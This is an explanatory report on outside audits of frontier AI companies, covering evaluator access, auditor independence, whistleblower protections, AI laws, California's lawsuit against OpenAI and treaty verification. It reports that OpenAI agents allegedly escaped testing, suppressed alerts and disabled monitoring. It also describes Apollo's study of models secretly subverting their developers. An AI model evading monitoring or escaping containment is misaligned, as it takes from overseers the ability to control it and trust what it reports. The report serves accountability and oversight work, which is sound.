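In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic announced the first arrangement in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI signed four agreements on 16 November. The terms below come mainly from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

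| Assessor | Company | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company computers, office space and access broadly like that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
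| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the largest reinforcement learning run | Two assessments, narrower in scope than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests for post-training | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined; mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish |

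Apollo's task shows what such access could add to a model test. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Checking the second claim resembles ordinary pre-release testing, but checking the others requires training records, monitoring data and people who can explain them.

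Apollo works under much tighter conditions than an employee does. OpenAI approves the staff Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. This rule may well deter an employee who has something awkward to say. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

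OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These are reasonable points about a pilot, but the pilot is still less than Altman promised. Thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors but also concludes that they fall short.

OpenAI's assessors have yet to report. If Apollo started in mid-November, its four months will end in mid-March 2027. METR's heavily redacted study of research at Anthropic, which began before the new arrangement and is separate from it, is the best indication of what deeper access can produce. METR had internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified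 tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also estimated that AI was responsible for much of this.

METR also used that access to check part of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had reviewed another section in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They had only the text, so they could judge the reasoning but not check it against the underlying data.

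METR's study comes close to AAL-2 in length and depth for one subject. A full AAL-2 audit would also cover areas such as information security and release decisions.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

METR relies mainly on donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reported about $17 million from its first large institutional grant. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models and needs their permission to see internal data, so it could still worry about whether they will invite it back.

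The developers also chose the assessors. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but Anthropic decides who meets this standard. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that Goodfire will use its own software platform both to monitor training and to help fix unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Brundage and colleagues recommend strict boundaries between auditing and other services, because an auditor who helped to build a safeguard has a reason to find that it works.

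Control over publication differs widely between the agreements:

| Engagement | What the company controls |
|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, February to October 2026 | Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though not secretly |
| METR inside Anthropic | No prior approval; redactions only in set categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design |
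| Apollo inside OpenAI | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic never used its veto in the reviews METR published, though outsiders might not know about a review it had blocked. The newer terms clearly improve on this. Under its agreement, Apollo also can't publish something it learned from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee says that a team skipped a safety check. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

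Fees have corrupted auditing before. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite this case and research on financial audits, which they say finds that such incentives systematically bias results in management's favour. They don't say how large the bias is, so their article can't show how much an AI developer's payments would distort an audit.

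In other industries, regulators worry when one client provides more than 10 or 15% of an audit firm's fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, or ten to keep each to 10%. There may not be enough frontier developers for that, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take on other clients. They also want payment to be independent of the audit's results, and propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

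Several larger reforms could reduce the dependence:

| Reform | How it would work | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | Developers pay into a fund, which chooses and pays the assessors | Developers still finance the system and control access |
| Random assignment | The fund or a regulator draws the auditor by lot from an approved list | A short list may contain few people with the right skills and no conflicts |
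| Accreditation | A recognised body certifies auditors and can withdraw the certificate | The developer may still choose and pay among certified firms |
| An overseer of auditors | A body inspects the audits themselves and can disqualify an auditor | The overseer needs scarce experts too, and legal authority |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an amount they estimated in 2025 at $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate after a set period. For oversight, Brundage and colleagues point to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

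Combining pooled fees with random assignment would address the financial problem most directly, because auditors could no longer win clients by being lenient or lose them by being strict. It would do little for METR, which already refuses fees but still needs companies to give it access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditor who is refused access without good reason should assume the worst and say so in the report, as financial auditors can. This would give the company a reason to cooperate even if the auditor can't compel it.

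### Objections to auditing

Some critics doubt that an invited evaluator can be independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

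METR's published work is a partial answer. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, corrected the survey result and said that the company might have passed a warning threshold. But in each of these reviews it also agreed that the overall risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator wants to publish that the overall risk from its host is not low. Gyges is right that Anthropic could end the arrangement, and only a legal duty to admit auditors would change that.

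Audits can also become a formality, especially once companies know what auditors will check. Brundage and colleagues would standardise the process but let auditors choose their own methods and widen the scope when they find a problem. This flexibility makes audits harder to prepare for, but it also makes two companies' results harder to compare. Each finding would also lapse when the facts behind it change, such as the model version or the safety settings.

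Developers have reason to worry about leaks from auditors. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later someone systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. Letting auditors work on the developer's own computers reduces the risk, but the developer might then be able to see what the auditors are examining, so auditors need a way to run tests in private.

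The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem to solve. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. $71 million would pay for 71 audits at the lowest AAL-2 price of $1 million each, but METR has to find the staff to do them. elizabethbarnes, writing for METR on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that METR competes directly with AI companies for researchers who understand the latest safety work.

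Many of those researchers have worked for a developer and still own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would let shareholders contribute to an audit of their own company if they disclose their holdings, but not lead it. Specialist subcontractors could handle subjects such as biology and computer security. AI agents could read more documents than any human team, but the Hugging Face investigation showed that their analysis can be unreliable. A small team therefore depends heavily on employees to tell it where to look, so OpenAI's limits on those conversations are a particularly serious obstacle.

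## What employees can report

An employee may know that a team threw away a bad test result, that a training run was never logged, or that a manager overruled a colleague who wanted to delay a release. An auditor could read all the company's records without finding any of this. Asking staff also requires no new chips, sensors or cryptography. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates both whistleblower programmes and interviews by inspectors as highly feasible within a year.

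Three of the six layers of evidence that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people: whistleblowing, interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies. They also list who would probably know about each kind of violation:

| Violation | People likely to know |
|---|---|
| False statements about a declared model or test | Researchers and engineers on the project; managers who ordered the deception; specialists who doctored the evidence |
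| Undeclared work in a known data centre | The same groups, and the staff who run the computing cluster |
| A hidden data centre | Also builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and power, and people in finance, procurement and legal departments |

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out data centre and supplier staff.

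### How a reporting programme works

A reporting programme should be open to anyone who might have relevant information, including contractors, former staff and suppliers' employees. They should be able to report to a body outside the company, such as a regulator. Using an internal hotline may get honest mistakes fixed faster, but the report can also reach the person accused.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the company and the verifier agree in advance on what staff may disclose. An employee could describe the suspected violation and say where to look, but could not hand over weights, data or code. A report such as "The team deleted the first run of the March biology test" is enough to start an investigation. The company and the verifier would also agree on what the verifier may ask, so that staff could tell the company if the verifier was seeking trade secrets.

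Encrypted messages offer little protection to someone whose employer or government has tampered with their computer or put a camera above their desk. For such cases, Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees visit a building the verifier controls. The company would have to send them regularly, for visits of equal length, so that nobody stands out by going or by staying longer. The company could send impostors or leave out the people who know most. To guard against this, the verifier can check the visitors against publications and social media, and ask them questions that someone in their job should be able to answer.

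During the visit, employees could read what their employer has declared about their own work. They would use an isolated computer, supervised by one representative of each side, with the screen hidden from both. An engineer might notice that the declaration lists 2,000 chips for her project, which had 5,000. She could report the difference without knowing whether her employer is hiding anything.

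Auditors still have to check an employee's report against logs, hashes or other witnesses, and doing so can expose the source. Suppose an employee says that one of 400 test folders is false. If the auditor asks for only that folder, the company will guess that somebody talked. If the auditor normally opens 200 folders, the false one would have had an even chance of being included without the tip, so its inclusion reveals much less. This doesn't help much if only three people knew about the falsehood.

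Rewards are common in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines their information helps bring in. Baker and colleagues cite about $600 million in awards for 2023, which at those rates implies fines of $2 billion to $6 billion. The US tax authority and the commodities regulator also pay rewards. To discourage invented accusations, Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for reports that someone can independently confirm. Basing rewards on fines is harder in AI safety, because a warning that stops a dangerous release in time may produce no fine.

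Someone who reports a treaty violation might need asylum as well as money. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that governments could pay for such reports, but that others may see this as paying citizens to betray their country. It also says the possibility of a report is likely to deter some violations.

Money doesn't seem to motivate most whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that at least 87% of the whistleblowers it covers appeared to act at least partly for moral reasons, and at least 90% were employees of the organisation at fault. Between 17 and 20 of the 30 (57–67%) suffered retaliation, and only 13% sought anonymity. People who stayed anonymous or whose employers silenced them are less likely to appear in these figures, because their cases are harder to study.

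### Interviews by an inspector

Inspectors can use structured interviews to question employees rather than wait for a whistleblower to come forward. An inspector asks several employees the same narrow questions separately, then compares their answers with one another and with the records. The inspector might ask which projects used a cluster in March, who could cancel a test, and how many runs failed. Employees who have agreed on a false story may contradict each other on details they did not rehearse. When interviews are routine, employees can also volunteer information without standing out.

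*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends holding interviews in neutral locations and guaranteeing the interviewees' safety. The inspector also needs to choose the interviewees, but Apollo cannot do so freely because OpenAI approves which staff it may talk to.

Choosing interviewees at random works poorly when few employees know about a violation. If 10 of 300 employees know and the inspector interviews 20 at random, the inspector has about a 50% chance of reaching any of the 10, and those reached may lie convincingly. Choosing by role is better. For example, a company that wanted to defeat the security features of its chips would probably need hardware security researchers. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 of them, so a verifier might be able to approach most of the leading ones.

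More reliable lie detectors would make interviews more informative, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments and employers could abuse them.

### The chance that somebody speaks up

Suppose that n people know about a violation and each would report it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report then follows the same formula as the chance of finding a false record in a random sample:

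1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| People who know | Each reports with probability 0.2% | Each reports with probability 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 100 | 18% | 87% |
| 287, as many as GPT-4's contributors | 44% | 99.7% |

Nobody has measured p for AI companies. In July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading developers signed a letter calling for slower development. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a post by Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, guessing that the signers made up 8 to 10% of those developers' staff. The share who would report their own team could be far lower, because signing a public letter reveals no secrets and each signer was joined by a thousand others.

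The formula also makes reporting look more reliable than it is. Only people who know about the violation can report it, and a careful company can keep that group small. Someone who prepares data for a forbidden run may think it is for a permitted one. The company can also choose loyal employees as the ones who know. If ten such employees each had a 0.2% chance of reporting, the verifier would have about a 2% chance of hearing anything, even if their thousand colleagues were much more willing to talk.

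Fear is a different problem because it affects everyone at once. Imagine that a company is equally likely to have an open culture, where each person has a 4% chance of reporting, or one where fear stops everyone from reporting. The average is still 2%. But with 100 people who know, the chance of at least one report is 49%, instead of 87% if they decided independently, and adding more people can't raise it above 50%. Employees' influence on each other can also help, since a first report may encourage others to confirm it.

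Automation could reduce n further. Baker and colleagues expect that companies will need fewer people as AI takes over engineering work, though they would still have executives and people who build and maintain data centres. They mention the idea of requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it could report doing so.

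### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows that contact with evaluators can be risky for employees. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

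The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to an outside researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted to help with its investigation, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

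OpenAI says the three fired employees violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the violations happened more than once and went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader told staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI also said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has not published details of the alleged violations.

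Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he had permission and had removed company secrets first. Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier and had reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

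The two accounts may partly describe the same events. If OpenAI objected to messages between its staff and METR's contractor, the dismissals could concern both contact with evaluators and the handling of information. The disagreement would then be about whether the information was confidential and whether staff were allowed to use that channel. The rules in force at the time and the investigators' findings could settle much of this, but neither is public. Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice, but they may also have erased evidence that would have cleared him.

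According to thezvi, most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record. In April 2024, the company fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak that he disputed. That record is a reason for suspicion but weak evidence about what happened in 2026. Thezvi also accepts that OpenAI may have legal or ethical reasons for not explaining itself.

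The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, along with agreements with the other assessors. In their letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang worries employees will not tell auditors what is going on. Korbak and Wang both have a stake in the dispute, but such fear would be understandable whichever account is true, because employees who don't know what the three fired researchers did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same.

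### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but many AI risks involve no illegal act. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) compare newer proposals meant to close this gap. They think the strongest is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

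| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act with the 2019 Whistleblower Directive | Proposed US federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | Pending |
| Who gets protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Protected reports | Violations of SB 53, and dangers from a "catastrophic" risk: over 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Breaches of the AI Act | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, public health or national security |

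The federal bill would cover the widest range of dangers. An engineer who thought a model might break out of its test environment could warn the government without having to identify a broken law or predict 50 casualties. Under the EU rules, the engineer would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had breached the AI Act. That requirement may not be very hard to meet for the largest models, because the Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks.

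The federal bill has not become law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to fast-track it in late September and that it was still pending in November. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If Congress passes neither version before its term ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe them as eager to investigate technology companies but say the form of their AI effort is still unclear.

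Even if the federal bill passes, an employee who tells a private evaluator such as METR about a skipped safety check may have no protection, because all three sets of rules mainly protect reports to the employer or the authorities. The bill also offers no reward for reporting. Existing US programmes may pay for some reports of false claims, for instance if a company has misled investors or overcharged the government, but a misleading safety test does not necessarily do either.

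Protection against retaliation usually means a right to complain afterwards, and an employer's motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a colleague, which she denies. Under the EU directive, however, once employees show that they made a report and suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

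Companies can also discourage reports without dismissing anyone. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The federal proposals would bar contracts that force employees to take future disputes to private arbitration, where the public would not hear about them.

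## What laws require and what a treaty would need

Whistleblower laws protect people who reveal that a company's statement is false. Other laws determine which statements the company has to make, who may check them and what happens if they are false. European and American rules require similar documents but differ widely in who can check them.

| Rule | What developers disclose | Who checks | What the checker can see | What follows a false statement |
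|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Technical documentation; for the largest models, also risk assessments and serious incidents | The European Commission | Any documents it requests, and the model itself | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents | No regular auditor; the attorney general can sue | No special access | Up to $1 million per violation |
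| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Much the same as SB 53 | A private auditor every year; for the largest developers, also a licensed verifier | All records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the job | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| White House accord (29 September 2026) | What the companies choose | An outside auditor | What the company allows | No legal penalty under the accord, which is voluntary |

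In Europe, a public authority, the European Commission, checks developers' claims. Its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first binding requests for information later that month. It can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, even if the model turns out to be harmless. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

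SB 53 works mainly through publication. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about following it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Two California bills from 2025 addressed who does the checking. SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors.

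### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Congressman Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, describes a federal system of verification in detail. It sorts developers into three tiers:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
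| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; summarise the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

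A safety framework consists largely of intentions, which are hard to verify. The bill would make them enforceable by requiring the developer to comply with its own framework. If a company wrote that it would pause training at a certain capability level and then kept training, it would break the law. It could still weaken the framework beforehand, as long as it published a justification within 30 days of the change. Federal minimum requirements would limit how much it could weaken the framework.

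The annual auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, which can largely be determined from records and interviews. The licensed verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the company's safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about this, because the definition includes no method for weighing a likely medical advance against a small chance of a thousand deaths.

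Both would have much better access than OpenAI has promised Apollo Research, whose staff may talk only to employees OpenAI has approved. The verifier would have to disclose any material limit on its access in its report, which it would send to the government and the company at the same time. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have to report this within seven days. Most public claims about safety come with no such requirement.

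The developer would still choose and pay its checkers, though the bill tries to limit the effect of this. The annual auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence. It can lose the licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to make the recommended changes. This threat matters because the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

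The ban on false statements covers the report on each new model but not launch announcements, interviews or blog posts, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute. A developer violates the ban only if it knowingly says something inaccurate or creates a false impression. If a court treated an uncorrected report as a continuing violation, a year's delay in correcting it could cost the developer up to $365 million.

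Like the EU's rules, the bill largely relies on developers' own compute figures. Its disclosure rules do not require a developer to list its chips or report how it used them. An auditor could request such records, but only if they were reasonably necessary to check the framework. A developer that understated its training compute might never be covered by the bill.

None of this is law yet. LegiScan's database entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. Like the whistleblower bill, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. According to an AI-written summary in BillTrack50's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill would also override state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which could remove much of what California, New York and Illinois require.

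### California's suit against OpenAI

A company can also be sued over statements that no AI law required it to make. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes two general laws, one forbidding unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and the other concerning public nuisances, which are harms to a whole community.

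Bonta's argument about misleading statements compares what OpenAI told the public with what he says happened:

| OpenAI's assurance, according to Bonta | What Bonta alleges |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped; it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |
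| It monitored its models robustly | Agents inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring |
| Its test environments were secure enough to prevent a breakout | OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing |

The assurance of "constant oversight" is easier to test than the assurance of "robust" monitoring, because a period when nobody was watching the agents would refute the first, while reasonable people could disagree about what counts as "robust". The court will need OpenAI's exact words and their dates, since an accurate description of its safeguards in 2025 does not become false because they failed in 2026. It will also need a definition of losing control. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself, and that they are not 80 confirmed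 cyberattacks.

California's law on business practices is stricter than the FRONTIER Act in one respect. The state generally has to show only that a statement was likely to mislead people, not that the company knew it was false. OpenAI could therefore lose on this claim even if everyone there believed the monitoring worked.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports his further statement that the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. His reply addresses the suggestion that OpenAI is unusually careless better than it addresses the claim about misleading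 statements, because other companies' failures would not make an inaccurate description of OpenAI's own monitoring true. No court has ruled on any of the allegations, which the state makes "on information and belief", meaning that it has yet to prove them.

The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so how violations are counted could matter more than the amount per violation. The two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, but $5 billion if each of a million misled customers did.

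A lawsuit can also produce evidence that an invited assessor can't demand. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. A judge can settle such a dispute by ordering OpenAI to hand over documents. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to contact it, and employees may respond.

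The case may lead companies to record or publish less, because Bonta takes some of his most striking evidence from OpenAI's own disclosures. OpenAI told his office about the 80 incidents, and it published the finding about disabled monitoring in October. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by making incident reports confidential and mandatory. However, state attorneys general could opt in to receive them, so a report could still lead to a lawsuit.

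### Why rival governments need more

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can question witnesses and ask a judge for documents, and he can trust that the state's courts aren't helping OpenAI hide a data centre. A foreign government checking compliance with a treaty can't count on such powers or on impartial courts, because the state it is checking controls the police, the courts and the buildings, and may have ordered the violation itself. China, for example, would have little reason to trust an audit by a verifier licensed by the US government.

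A company that evades a domestic rule may gain an advantage over its competitors, but a government that cheats on a treaty may gain a military advantage over a rival that limits its own AI. Baker and colleagues therefore look for methods that work even against a state determined to conceal a violation. They also suggest that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so that inspectors would not have to prove what happened at a site they could not enter.

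Many designs for such a treaty already exist. Ansari describes a proposal by Belfield for four linked institutions: national rules based on compute, an international AI agency, an agreement on secure chips, and a partnership of US allies to build frontier AI. Another group proposes a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine chip registries and offline licences with hardware limits on the number of operations. Ansari found that, as of April 2026, such proposals were still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. They also depend on the least mature technology. A domestic regulator can do a good deal with billing records and self-reported figures, but a treaty between rivals would most need tamper-resistant counters on chips, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and limits built into the hardware.

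### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues do not rely on any single technology. They describe six layers of verification, three that use devices and three that use people:

| Layer | What it would do | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features | AI chips record traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Gives the most detailed view of what chips do | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
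| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate how much work took place, and a trusted cluster re-runs samples of the declared work | Fit existing chips | The instruments, clusters and tests need further development |
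| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations privately, within agreed limits | Nearly ready to use | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between employees' answers | Simple, with many precedents | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | A government can act alone | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

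In this scheme, FlexHEG belongs with the network taps because its guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else. Satellite images and public information are supplements because they are easier to evade.

According to Baker and colleagues, the layers are largely independent, and a full version of any one of them could verify compliance by itself. But each extra layer multiplies the odds against a cheat only if the layers fail for different reasons.

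Suppose, for illustration, that network taps and analogue sensors would each miss a violation 30% of the time. If their failures were unrelated, both would miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But both probably need a trusted cluster to analyse their data. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the prover can deceive the cluster, in which case both layers fail, and that each otherwise misses the violation 12.5% of the time. Each layer still misses 30% overall, but the chance that both do is now

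0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 21%

A third layer that depended on the same cluster could not bring the share of violations missed below 20%. Adding interviews that missed 30% of violations for unrelated reasons would reduce it to about 6%.

Taps and sensors require lasting access to the building and protection against tampering. All three device-based layers also have to cope with deceptive software, because a prover could write a program that looks like the declared work in a chip's log, on a network tap and when someone re-runs a sample. Baker and colleagues list detecting disguised code or data as an unsolved problem for both chip features and analogue sensors. Verifiers face a similar task when they use taps to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared work.

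Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend largely on the same employees, so a government weakens both if it shares the secret with only a few loyal people or threatens their families. Intelligence agencies depend less on willing witnesses, although their informants may come from the same small group.

Two different layers may therefore be more useful than three similar ones. With power meters and interviews, for example, a cheater would have to both fool an instrument and keep people quiet. Even all six layers together would not cover a violation that needs only a few hundred chips, because they are meant for larger operations.

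### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear inspection is the usual model for AI treaties, and it fits in some ways. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few specialised facilities. Ansari adds that governments can restrict access to chips and measure computing work in operations, much as they control and weigh nuclear material.

Accounting for compute differs from accounting for plutonium, however, because missing plutonium still exists and inspectors can look for it. Missing chip-hours have already been used, and what remains is a file of model weights that anyone can copy and carry away on a disk. Inspectors who find the chips may not find the model, and seizing one copy does not remove the others.

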